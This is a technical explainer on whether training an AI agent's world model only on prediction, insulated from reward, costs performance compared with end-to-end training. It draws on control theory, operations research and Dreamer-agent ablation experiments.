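# The performance cost of insulating an AI agent's world model from reward, compared with end-to-end training

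## What it means to insulate a world model from reward

A world model is the part of an AI agent that predicts what will happen next, given what the agent has observed and what it does. Developers train an insulated world model on prediction alone, so signals from reward or from the choice of actions never change it. In end-to-end training, they let those signals change the world model too, and the resulting model is coupled. The performance cost of insulation is how much better a coupled agent does its tasks than an otherwise identical agent with an insulated world model. This cost can be zero, or negative if the insulated agent does better.

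Some proposals for safer AI depend on insulation, so it matters how much insulation reduces performance. The larger the reduction, the more reason competing developers have to train the world model on reward.

### The parts of an agent

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward that follows its actions. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes an agent with separate, identifiable parts. Its world model holds knowledge, such as that a dropped ball bounces. The reward comes from outside the agent, which cannot look up what reward a hypothetical situation would bring. From the rewards it actually receives, the agent learns a reward model, which predicts the reward on a single step, and a value function, which estimates the sum of rewards still to come. The policy, often a separate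 network, uses these parts to choose actions.

An agent like this can practise without acting in the real world. Its world model generates a possible future, the reward model and value function score it, and the total is the imagined return. The real return is the total reward the agent collects when it acts. The two can differ widely, and much of the argument about insulation concerns which one is used to train the world model.

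A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are simply adjustable numbers. Training scores the network with a loss L, lower when the network does better, and computes the gradient ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss would change if the weight w moved slightly. Each weight then takes a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size. Suppose the world model has weights w and passes its output z to the policy. A loss on the agent's actions then reaches w by the chain rule, ∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂w. Unless someone intervenes, training the policy also retrains the world model.

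### Blocking the gradient

The standard intervention is the stop-gradient, a basic operation in the software libraries PyTorch and JAX. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, define it by what it does in each direction. Applied to the output z of the world model, their rule is:

sg(z) = z in the forward pass, and ∂sg(z)/∂w = 0 in the backward pass

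The policy receives the same values as before, and its own weights update as usual. The zero derivative makes the chain-rule product zero, so no gradient from the actions reaches the world model's weights, w.

Freezing is a different operation that keeps a module's weights fixed but may still let a gradient pass through to other parts of the agent. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, an agent for games and control tasks. Dreamer improves its policy by sending gradients of its value estimates back through imagined states to the actions that led to them, while the world model stays fixed. Insulation depends on whether a signal changes the world model's weights.

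Shen and colleagues point out that the updates produced with stop-gradients need not be the gradient of any objective, and that training can in principle cycle without making progress. If a stop-gradient separates the world model from the policy and the data is fixed, this problem doesn't affect the world model, which is still trained by gradient descent on an ordinary prediction loss. The policy is at a disadvantage because it has to learn from features that keep changing during training and that no gradient adjusts to improve the policy.

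### Degrees of insulation

Insulation comes in degrees, according to which signals may change the world model's weights.

| Arrangement | What changes the world model | Where this pushes it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Nowhere |
| Prediction loss only | Errors in predicting observations | Accuracy about what happens |
| Reward-prediction gradient added | Errors in predicting reward as well | Accuracy, with extra attention to whatever carries reward |
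| Action-imitation gradient added | Errors in copying demonstrated actions as well | Features that help to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour |
| Return-maximising gradient added | The slope of real or imagined return as well | Whatever raises the return, accurate or not |

Action imitation involves no reward, but it still couples the world model to action selection, because learning to choose actions shapes the model. Most robot and driving models use action imitation.

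*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a very strict case. Ha and Schmidhuber had an agent drive at random in a car-racing game 10,000 times, then trained two networks, with about 4.8 million weights in total, to compress the images and predict the next ones. These networks had no access to the reward. A controller with 867 weights then learned to steer from their outputs through an evolutionary search for higher scores. It averaged 906 points over 100 trials, where 900 counts as solving the game. *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) traces this arrangement to work from 1990, in which a controller learned through a predictive model whose weights stayed fixed during the controller's training, although that model did predict reward as one of the controller's inputs. The degree of insulation can also change as a single agent trains. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World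 Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), the network first learns to predict video, then trains with added losses for imitating actions and predicting reward, and is finally frozen while the policy and value estimate learn.

Predicting reward and maximising it are easy to confuse because both use reward in training, but they affect a world model's forecasts differently. A reward-prediction gradient penalises a forecast of 10 points when 2 arrive as much as a forecast of 2 when 10 arrive, while a return-maximising gradient always favours the higher forecast. This difference matters when interpreting an ablation, an experiment that removes one signal and leaves the rest alone. If performance drops when experimenters remove reward prediction, then reward prediction was helping the model learn which details of a scene matter, but the drop is not evidence that an agent benefits from a world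 model that overestimates reward.

Learning to predict reward can itself change a world model. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes argues that the human brain treats its sense of good and bad as one more sensory input to predict, and groups things into concepts partly by how good or bad they seem, which is why words such as "pest" and "roadblock" imply disapproval. He suspects that evolution kept this feature because it helps people make good decisions. A machine trained to predict reward might likewise group things partly by how much reward they bring, while still modelling the world accurately.

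### Why insulate, and what gets through anyway

The reason to insulate a world model from reward is that beliefs should be based on evidence, not on what is rewarded. Byrnes gives the example of a person who opens an empty wallet. However much they want to see cash, they see that the wallet is empty, because the brain trains its world model on sensory input. Scott Alexander imagines the alternative in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual cortex that learned from reward would learn not to see lions, and the person would then be eaten by one. LawZero, a research organisation, applies the same idea to AI design. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. The proposal goes back to *Superintelligent Agents Pose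 Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which describes a predictor with no explicit reward signal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls the training "consequence-invariant", meaning that what happens in the world after the system issues a prediction never serves as a training signal.

Blocking a gradient may not be enough to insulate a world model from reward. One objection to Byrnes's division is that a module may contain more than its label suggests. A policy and a value function are likely to develop specialised world models of their own, and content about values and plans can end up in the module labelled as the world model unless designers prevent it. It is therefore sensible to judge an agent by the signals that train each part, and to look for every route by which reward can influence them.

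Reward can still influence the world model through the agent's behaviour, which affects what data the model learns from. Byrnes calls this a loophole. A person cannot just decide to believe that some political group is violent, but they can come to believe it by searching for and reading fifty news stories about its violent members. Likewise, a robot that avoids unrewarding rooms will have poor data about them, even with stop-gradients. Ha and Schmidhuber avoided this problem by using a random driver, though random behaviour would reveal little of a more complicated world. Developers can also let reward influence the world model when they keep the models that score well and discard the rest.

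Byrnes thinks it is possible to build an advanced AI whose desires never affect its beliefs, but only by crippling its competence or the speed at which it learns. He argues that an AI that directs its own thinking and chooses what to learn can fall into motivated reasoning, and he finds it hard to believe that an AI that doesn't do these things will do innovative science. This is a plausibility argument without measurements to support it. It also concerns a much stricter separation than a stop-gradient provides, since an agent can freely choose what to look at while its world model learns from prediction loss alone. Byrnes could therefore be right about full separation even if blocking gradients reduces performance only slightly.

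### A worked example

The harm that insulation guards against shows up in a forecast of a single number. An event happens with true probability 0.30. In each round the agent forecasts a probability p and decides whether to act. Acting gains 10 if the event happens and loses 5 if it does not, so the agent expects

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

from acting, which is positive only when p is above 1/3. Declining earns nothing.

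A forecast trained only on log loss receives a penalty of −ln p when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. The average penalty is lowest at p = 0.30, so the agent correctly declines.

Now add 0.02 times the imagined return from acting. Training maximises

0.3 ln p + 0.7 ln(1 − p) + 0.02(15p − 5)

and the slope is zero where 0.3/p − 0.7/(1 − p) + 0.3 = 0, or 3p² + 7p − 3 = 0. The forecast settles near 0.37. At that value the agent imagines a profit of about 0.55 per round, so it acts, and in reality it loses 0.5 per round on average. The log loss has gone up only from 0.611 to 0.622, which a developer watching prediction quality could easily miss.

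The damage depends on the size of the weight. With a weight below 0.01, the forecast is too high but stays under 1/3, and the agent still declines. At 0.1, the forecast rises to about 0.64. Its starting point can also matter. If the agent may also imagine declining, for a return of zero, the extra term has no slope below 1/3, so a forecast that begins at 0.30 stays there, while one that begins at 0.5 falls only to 0.37.

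Reward prediction does not have this effect. Suppose the agent instead learns to predict the payoff from acting, 15p − 5, by minimizing squared error. The observed payoffs average −0.5, so the best forecast is again p = 0.30.

Some researchers add an optimistic term on purpose. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) start from an objective like the one above, the log-likelihood of the data plus a small weight times imagined return. They use it to encourage exploration, because an agent that overrates an untried option will try it, and the result can then correct the belief. In the underlying theory, the bias fades because the weight shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, unlike in the worked example, where the bias never fades. When they added a version of the term to a Dreamer agent, with a constant weight of 0.0001, the average score on 26 Atari games rose from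 97% to 153% of the human level. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all of that rise, so the average is a poor guide to the typical game. A weight of 0.1 made performance drastically worse.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) produces a similarly optimistic world model by a different method, training the model and policy on one shared objective. The optimal model gives each trajectory a probability in proportion to its true probability times its return. A second term in the objective penalises unrealistic transitions, which keeps the agent from being misled by its own model and makes the objective a lower bound on the logarithm of the real return.

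Real return would affect the forecast quite differently. In the worked example, it is zero for every forecast below 1/3 and −0.5 for every forecast above it. Moving p from 0.37 to 0.45 leaves the return unchanged, as does moving it from 0.30 to 0.20. The gradient affects the forecast only around 1/3, where a small shift changes the decision, and there it lowers the forecast, away from the losing bet. Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* quotes a related point about the lion from a reader named Fox, that reinforcement learning compares the future that follows an action with the futures that follow the alternatives. Being eaten is worse than running away, so real reward would train a visual cortex to see lions, but it would train the cortex to see only things that affect behavior. Similarly, forecasts of 0.05 and 0.30 both lead the agent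 to decline and both earn zero, so real return would not train the agent to prefer the accurate one.

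## What theory says about the cost of training the model separately

Under some conditions, training a predictive model separately from the part of the agent that uses it provably does not reduce performance. The oldest proofs come from control theory, which studies how to steer systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Later work in reinforcement learning and operations research shows where a loss of performance comes from when the conditions fail. The most important condition is that some setting of the model's weights matches the truth. A model with no such setting is called misspecified. It will make errors however it is trained, and the training signal determines where those errors fall.

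### Where separation costs nothing

An autopilot has to steer an aircraft whose exact position and speed it cannot observe. In the textbook version of this problem, the state x and the instrument readings y follow

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

y(t) = C x(t) + noise

where u is the control and the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve). The controller minimises the expected sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises both distance from the target and effort. The matrices Q and R play the part that reward plays for a learning agent.

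Under the separation principle, the best controller for this problem has two parts that engineers can design independently. A Kalman filter estimates the state from the readings so far, and a control rule multiplies that estimate, x̂, by a matrix K. Q and R affect K but not the filter. An engineer who changes the goal can therefore keep the old filter, and training the filter on the goal could not improve the controller.

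Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, review the standard proof. Apart from terms that no controller can change, the expected cost depends on how far u is from Kx, the control that would be best if the state were visible. In one dimension this splits into

E[(u − Kx)²] = E[(u − Kx̂)²] + K²Σ

where Σ is the variance of the estimation error. Setting u = Kx̂ makes the first term zero, and the most accurate filter makes K²Σ as small as possible whatever K is. The argument only works if Σ does not depend on the controls, which early authors often assumed without proof. It holds in the usual discrete-time problem. In continuous time, a nonlinear controller might conceivably extract extra information from the readings, and ruling that out takes careful work.

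This assumes that the engineer knows A, B and C. An agent that has to learn them can fit a model to data and then act as if the model were exact, which is called certainty equivalence. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved that if the estimates of A and B are each within ε of the truth, and ε is small enough, the controller's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most a constant times ε². Estimation error typically shrinks like 1/√N with N samples, so the extra cost shrinks like 1/N. Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a controller that allows for model error. Its bound on the extra cost is weaker, proportional to ε, but holds for larger errors. Treating a separately trained model as exact therefore works well when the model is accurate but is risky otherwise.

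Most tasks that interest AI developers break these assumptions. Gaussian noise matters least, since Georgiou and Lindquist extend the principle to noise with sudden jumps. Linear dynamics and quadratic costs matter more, because they make a single best guess of the state enough. For example, a self-driving car might judge a pedestrian equally likely to be on the left or the right of the road. A planner that received only the average position would treat the pedestrian as being in the middle and steer to one side, where the pedestrian may actually be.

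If the estimator passes on the full probability distribution over states, separation holds much more widely. According to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), the main remaining question is which data the controller has when it decides, known as the information pattern. Separation can fail when several controllers see different data. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen constructed a two-step problem of this kind, with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, in which some nonlinear control rules outperform every linear one.

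Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) note in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that learning a model from one-step predictions is optimal in theory, as long as the policy accounts for all remaining uncertainty about the model. Tracking that uncertainty is generally intractable. No agent can compute the full distribution over the states of a realistic world, let alone over all the models that might describe it. Real agents therefore have to approximate, and the best approximation depends on what the agent will use it for.

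### How prediction errors turn into lost return

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how much an approximate model can cost. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Let ε_T be the largest total error in the model's probabilities for the next state, and ε_R the largest error in its reward predictions. For every policy, the value that the model forecasts then differs from the true value by at most

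ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Errors in predicting the next state count in proportion to the square of the horizon, while errors in predicting reward count only in proportion to the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less severe.

An agent that plans in the model and then acts in the world can fall short of the best policy by at most twice this amount, because it may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it picks. No coupled agent can do better than the best policy, so coupling can improve performance by at most the same amount. The loss from insulation is therefore small if training on prediction alone makes the errors small enough.

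In practice the cap is often too high to be useful. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If the model misjudges rewards not at all and next-state probabilities by ε_T = 0.1, the lemma allows a value error of 495. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the way the usual proof adds up errors. It lets the model misplace a further share of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. By tracking how much of the forecast still overlaps with the truth, they obtain the bound

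1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which gives 83 for the same numbers. Doubled, to cover the planned policy, even this exceeds 100. With ε_T = 0.01 the value error is at most 33, against 49.5 under the original lemma.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the new bound, so it cannot be tightened without further assumptions. In their example, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but the model wrongly predicts a 5% chance per step (when ε_T = 0.1) of falling into a state with no reward. The model greatly underestimates the return, but the agent loses none because its actions make no difference. A bound on value errors has to allow for model errors in the worst possible place, but those errors reduce return only if they change the agent's choices.

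Wei and colleagues give a version of the lemma for a model trained on data from an earlier policy, with one term for the model's average error on those data and another for how far the new policy departs from the old one. Keeping the policies close is awkward because the aim is usually to improve on the old policy quickly. The model's error may stay above zero even with infinite data if the model is too small or misspecified. Poor data can also cause errors in a coupled model, but when the problem is a limit on what the model can represent, coupling can change which errors it makes.

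### A worked example

A company chooses between options A and B in three equally common situations, x = 0, 1 and 2. A costs 0, 0 and 9 in these situations, and B always costs 2. The best policy is to pick A in the first two situations and B in the last, for an average cost of 0.67. The company predicts the cost of A with a straight line. No straight line passes through all three points, so the model is misspecified.

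| | True cost of A | Prediction of −1.5 + 4.5x | Prediction of −3 + 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| x = 2 | 9 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 4.5 | 8.67 |
| Average cost of the choices | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Least squares, an ordinary prediction loss, selects the line −1.5 + 4.5x. At x = 1 this line predicts a cost of 3 for A, so the company picks B and pays 2 when A would have cost nothing. The line −3 + 4x has nearly twice the squared error, but its predictions are on the correct side of 2 in every situation, so training on the cost of the resulting choices would favour it. Insulation therefore doubles the company's costs.

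With a quadratic model, least squares finds the curve 4.5x² − 4.5x, which passes through all three points, and the company chooses correctly everywhere. The extra cost came from misspecification, so making the model more flexible removed it without any coupling.

Misspecification does not always cause a loss. If B cost 4, the least-squares line would lead to the right choice in every situation, because its predictions for A would always fall on the correct side of B's price. A line chosen for one decision can also do worse than the least-squares line on another. If the price of B rises to 6, the line −3 + 4x predicts 5 for A at x = 2, so the company picks A, pays 9, and pays an average of 3 across all situations. The least-squares line predicts 7.5, so the company picks B and pays an average of 2.

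### Estimating first or optimising throughout

Operations researchers have studied this comparison in general. Their name for the separate method is estimate-then-optimise. It fits the parameters θ of a model to past observations z by maximum likelihood, then takes the decision w(θ) that the fitted model rates best. Integrated estimation and optimisation instead picks the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the same observations:

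separate: choose θ to maximise Σ log p(z; θ)

integrated: choose θ to minimise Σ cost(w(θ), z)

The integrated method ties the model to real costs, so training does not push the model toward optimism. Researchers score both methods by regret, the expected extra cost compared with the best possible decision.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves that which method has lower regret depends on whether the model family contains the truth. If it does and data are plentiful, the separate method does better on average, and its regret is also no more likely than the integrated method's to exceed any given level. This is because maximum likelihood estimates the parameters with the smallest statistical error possible in large samples. If the family does not contain the truth, the order reverses,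 and as data accumulate the separate method's regret levels off at a value at least as high as the integrated method's. In the worked example, the separate method's regret levels off at 0.67 and the integrated method's at 0.

No real model is exactly right, but training the model separately can still have an advantage when the error is small and data are limited. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for limited amounts of data. It measures misspecification mainly by δ, the difference in true cost between the decisions made with the best-fitting model and those made with the model that leads to the best decisions. When δ is large, the integrated method does better. When the model is only slightly wrong, large regrets are less likely under the separate method, so a small flaw in the model can matter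 less than the efficient use of data.

The separate method can also learn much faster. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives a simple example in which a feature X lies between −1 and 1, the cost coefficient Y equals X plus noise, and the decision-maker picks a number z between −1 and 1 to minimise Yz. The best decision switches from 1 to −1 at X = 0, and the learner has to find that point. The separate method estimates it by averaging the differences between X and Y over all n observations, and its regret is σ²/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the noise. The integrated method picks the switching point that would have given the lowest total Yz on the data. It cannot distinguish between points that lie between the same two neighbouring values of X, because they lead to the same decisions and therefore the same total. Like the real return in the earlier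 forecasting example, that total carries no information about differences that would not have changed a decision. In simulations the integrated method's regret fell roughly as n^(−2/3). At these rates, cutting regret tenfold takes ten times as much data with the separate method and about 32 times as much with the integrated method.

Their general result includes a number α that is larger when near-ties between decisions are rarer. If the model family contains the truth, and under some further conditions, regret shrinks at the following rates, leaving out logarithmic factors:

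separate: n^(−(1+α)/2)

integrated: n^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

At α = 0, where near-ties can be arbitrarily common, both rates are n^(−1/2), and the separate method's advantage grows with α.

Hu and colleagues also tested the two methods on finding the lowest-cost route across a 5 × 5 grid, where travel costs depended on five features through a complicated formula. The separate method did better when the model family contained the formula. When they used a simple linear model, which did not contain it, the integrated method did better, though its routes could still be poor. With a flexible model that could approximate the formula without containing it, the separate method's regret fell towards zero while the integrated method's stayed higher. This third case most resembles a neural network, but the comparison was not quite even, because the exact integrated objective was too hard to optimise. They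 used an approximation instead, and for the flexible model with more than 500 observations they also had to use an optimiser that needed less computation. That difficulty may explain some of the integrated method's higher regret, and developers of coupled agents could face it too.

### Value equivalence

An agent that plans over many steps needs a different standard for when a wrong model is good enough. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supply one. Many planners improve an estimate v of how good each state is by looking one step ahead in the model. For a policy π, this step, called the Bellman operator, is

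T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where π supplies the action a, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. Take a set of policies Π and a set of functions V. Two models, with operators T and T̃, are value equivalent with respect to Π and V if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

A planner that uses only these policies and functions gets identical results from both models, however much they disagree about everything else.

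The larger Π and V are, the fewer models qualify. If Π contains every policy and V every function, only the true model does. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 360 degrees of freedom. A formula in the paper implies that, if the policies cover all four actions and V contains five independent functions, at most 200 degrees of freedom remain among the equivalent models. A developer can use this freedom to pick a simpler model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, describes the benefit as being able to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

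Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model family contains one. Maximum likelihood spreads a limited model's errors regardless of which policies and functions the planner will use. The worked example has a similar problem, but the line −3 + 4x is not value equivalent to the truth because it predicts the wrong costs, even though it leads to the right choices.

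They also tested the idea on small tasks, including catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart, using models with limited capacity. Models trained for value equivalence generally produced better policies than models trained by maximum likelihood, especially when capacity was tightly limited. In the pole-balancing test, V consisted of randomly generated neural networks, which contain no information about the task's reward. Some of the benefit may therefore come from fitting the model to the kinds of function the agent can represent, and an insulated model could get that part of the benefit too.

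When V contains the value functions of the task itself, as it roughly does in MuZero, DeepMind's agent for board and video games, reward does shape the model. Training still pushes the model to make its value predictions accurate rather than high. Such a model may be badly wrong about anything that does not affect the value of the policies in question, and those errors start to hurt performance if the task changes.

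### The price of exploring without a reward

Theorists have also measured the effect of keeping reward out of data collection. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that first explores an environment without any reward. The agent then receives an arbitrary reward function and has to find a policy within ε of the best without collecting more data.

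Their algorithm first learns a set of policies that together reach every state that any policy can reach with reasonable probability. It can ignore the remaining states because they hardly affect the return. It then gathers data by running policies picked at random from this set, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting. It can use the same data to plan separately for any number of reward functions. However, the agent needs about S times as many episodes as one that knows its reward from the start, where S is the number of states.

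Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that this factor is unavoidable in environments whose rules may change from step to step. For A actions and episodes of H steps, the numbers of episodes are as follows, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as ε shrinks.

| What the agent must prepare for | Episodes needed |
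|---|---|
| One reward function, known in advance | H³SA/ε² |
| Any reward function from a fixed, limited list | H³SA/ε² |
| Any reward function whatsoever | H³S²A/ε² |

With 1,000 states, preparing for every possible reward takes about 1,000 times as many episodes as preparing for one. Roughly speaking, this is because an agent with a known reward only has to learn one number for each action, the average value of what follows, while an agent that must be ready for any reward has to learn the probability of every possible next state.

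The middle row matters most for insulation. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm explores without observing any reward and estimates transition probabilities by counting. This is stricter than a stop-gradient, since it also keeps reward out of data collection. The algorithm still matches the best possible rate for a known reward, as long as the eventual reward comes from a list whose size is at most polynomial in S, A and H. So in environments small enough for a table of states, an insulated model need not require more data at high accuracy. The extra factor of S comes from requiring the model to serve all possible goals at once.

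The factor can disappear when the environment has more structure. In a linear environment, a known list of d features determines rewards and transitions. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) proves that the number of episodes needed in such environments grows with d² whether or not the agent knows the reward while exploring. Low-rank environments have the same structure, but the agent has to discover the features. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (2023) proves that the number of episodes needed for reward-free exploration in low-rank environments grows with the number of actions, unlike in linear ones. That result compares unknown features with known ones, so it doesn't show whether seeing the reward would help an agent discover the features.

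### Large neural networks

These theorems do not cover a large neural network trained on video or text. Bounds that depend on the number of states are meaningless for images, since even a black-and-white picture of 64 × 64 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states. The 2023 theorem in favour of estimate-then-optimise requires the model to have no more parameters than the decision has dimensions. Networks with billions of weights violate this, because many different settings of the weights lead to the same decisions.

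It is also unclear whether a large network counts as misspecified. It can in principle approximate almost any function, which favours separate training, but limits on size, data and training time force it to leave out much of what a camera records. A prediction loss may also use capacity to model moving leaves, which are irrelevant to a driving policy. As a result, δ can't be inferred from the architecture alone. The theorems also assume that training finds nearly the best parameters for its objective, which neural network training does not guarantee. An extra signal from reward or actions could make good parameters easier or harder to find.

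The integrated method in operations research has a known cost function, so it can calculate from each past observation what every possible decision would have cost. An agent usually observes only the reward for the action it took, and needs either more trials or an estimate from its own model to judge the alternatives. The theoretical advantage of coupling under misspecification therefore applies to training on real costs, and does not automatically carry over to training on imagined return.

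## Game and simulation experiments that switch the reward signal off

Researchers can't tell from theory whether a large neural network is misspecified enough for coupling to help, so they have to test it. The simplest test is to take a working agent, block the reward gradient to its world model, and train it again. Most such tests use the Dreamer agents, which learn their behaviour inside their own world models.

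### How a Dreamer agent learns

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, introduced DreamerV2, the second agent in the series. At each time step an encoder compresses the current image x into a short code z, and a recurrent network keeps a running memory h of earlier codes and actions. Several small networks, called heads, read h and z. One redraws the image, one predicts the reward r, and one predicts c, whether the episode continues. A dynamics predictor also guesses z from h alone, before the image arrives, which allows the model to run forward without any images. The world model trains on the sum of four losses:

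−ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z) + β · KL

The KL term measures how far the dynamics predictor's output was from the code that the encoder computed using the image, and β is a fixed weight.

The agent then learns how to behave by training on imagined futures 15 steps long that start from states in its stored experience. As in the original Dreamer, the world model stays fixed during this stage. Only the policy, called the actor, and the value function, called the critic, learn. Over 200 million frames of an Atari game, DreamerV2 trained its actor on 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs. The agent uses the improved actor to collect more experience, and the cycle repeats.

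An ordinary Dreamer agent is therefore already insulated from the return-maximising gradient. The ablations remove something milder, the reward-prediction gradient, by changing the second loss to

−ln p(r | sg(h), sg(z))

The reward head still learns to predict reward, but only from features that it cannot alter.

In DreamerV3, the next agent in the series, the critic also trains on replayed real experience, and its errors in predicting value help train the world model. The ablation blocks this gradient and the one from reward prediction, both of which push the model towards accurate rather than optimistic predictions.

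### Results with image reconstruction

Hafner and colleagues trained a separate DreamerV2 agent on each of 55 Atari games, blocking either the reward gradient or the gradient from reconstructing the image. They counted scores within 5% of each other as a tie. To get the average in the last column, they divided each score by the human world record, capped the result at 1, and took the mean over all games.

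| Gradient blocked | Games improved | Games worsened | Ties | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.01 |

Without the image gradient, the agent learned almost nothing. Blocking the reward gradient made little difference: 37 games split 22 to 15, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Hafner and colleagues suggest that some games improved because the features were less specific to past rewards and therefore generalised better to new situations.

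One average counts against insulation. When the reward gradient was off, the uncapped mean score measured against a professional player, instead of the world record, fell from 11.33 to 6.18. However, a few games dominate that mean, and the median rose slightly, from 1.64 to 1.68. The 11.33 may also be a copying error, because it matches the mean for a later version of DreamerV2 whose other averages are all different.

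Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, repeated the test with DreamerV3 on 14 tasks chosen for variety. The learning curves show that performance depends mainly on reconstruction, while the reward and value gradients improve it further on some of the tasks. This result is less favourable to insulation than the Atari result, as one would expect from a test that removes two signals instead of one. Hafner and colleagues concluded that future agents could train their world models on large amounts of video with no rewards attached.

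A world model trained to reconstruct images can miss small objects that matter to the task. Hafner and colleagues suspect this is why DreamerV2 did poorly on Video Pinball, where the ball takes up a single pixel and a model that ignores it can still reconstruct the image almost perfectly. DreamerV2's world model was also trained with the reward gradient, but this did not make up for the problem.

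### Results without image reconstruction

Many newer world models predict a compressed code of the next observation instead of reconstructing the image. This saves capacity but no longer trains the model to keep every detail. Reward seems to matter more in these models.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaced DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with a loss for predicting the next image's code. The new agent scored 16.2% on Crafter, a simplified version of the building and survival game Minecraft, against 14.5% for DreamerV3. The score gives extra weight to rare achievements. Blocking the reward head's gradient reduced the new agent's score by about a fifth, to 12.7%. If Hauri and Zenke trained seven copies of the ablated agent, as they did in their main comparison, this drop is about three and a half standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. Removing the new prediction loss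 reduced the score to 3.2%.

The same comparison included *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024), which has the opposite kind of insulation. Its world model gets no gradient from image reconstruction and instead learns to predict rewards, values and past actions, following MuZero. Hauri and Zenke measured a Crafter score of only 7.3% for MuDreamer and attribute the gap to the weak signal that actions provide there. Burchi and Timofte found that MuDreamer roughly matched DreamerV3 on a set of Atari games and outperformed it on control tasks with unrelated video in the background. DreamerV3 used capacity to model the video and sometimes failed to capture details that mattered for the task. Its reward gradient was also on in these tests, so adding reward prediction to reconstruction was not enough to ensure that the model captured those details.

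Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *MA-JEPA*, tested two gradients together on battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit in a team and sees only its own surroundings. Every agent has a local world model, and during training a joint model predicts what each agent will see next from the states and actions of the whole team. The experiment varied which of the joint model's losses could change the local models. The outcome gradient comes from predicting reward, the end of the episode and which units survive. The embedding gradient comes from predicting the code of each agent's next observation. The average win rates on three maps were:

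| | Embedding gradient on | Embedding gradient off |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gradient on | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Outcome gradient off | 69.8% | 73.9% |

The outcome gradient added 7.2 points when the embedding gradient was on and subtracted 2.8 points when the embedding gradient was off. Its effect also depended on the map. Removing the outcome gradient from the full agent raised the win rate on 2s3z but lowered it on 3s_vs_4z, where units have to repeatedly approach an enemy, strike and retreat. Removing it also made results on 3s_vs_4z vary much more between runs.

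These differences are hard to separate from noise. Each setting had only three training runs, and in the main results the full agent's win rate on 2s3z had a standard deviation of 14.5 points between runs. The joint model still learned from reward in all four versions, and the agents used its predictions when they trained in imagination. The experiment therefore measures the effect of insulating only one part of the world model.

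Predicting reward can make a model's other predictions more accurate. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains a model that generates video of a robot's actions, together with a head that predicts whether the robot succeeds. The researchers report that the model's visual accuracy fell by about 30% when they removed the head. They conclude that the head helped the model distinguish the outcomes of different actions. A successful grasp and a near miss may differ by only a few pixels, and an ordinary video loss gives those pixels little weight.

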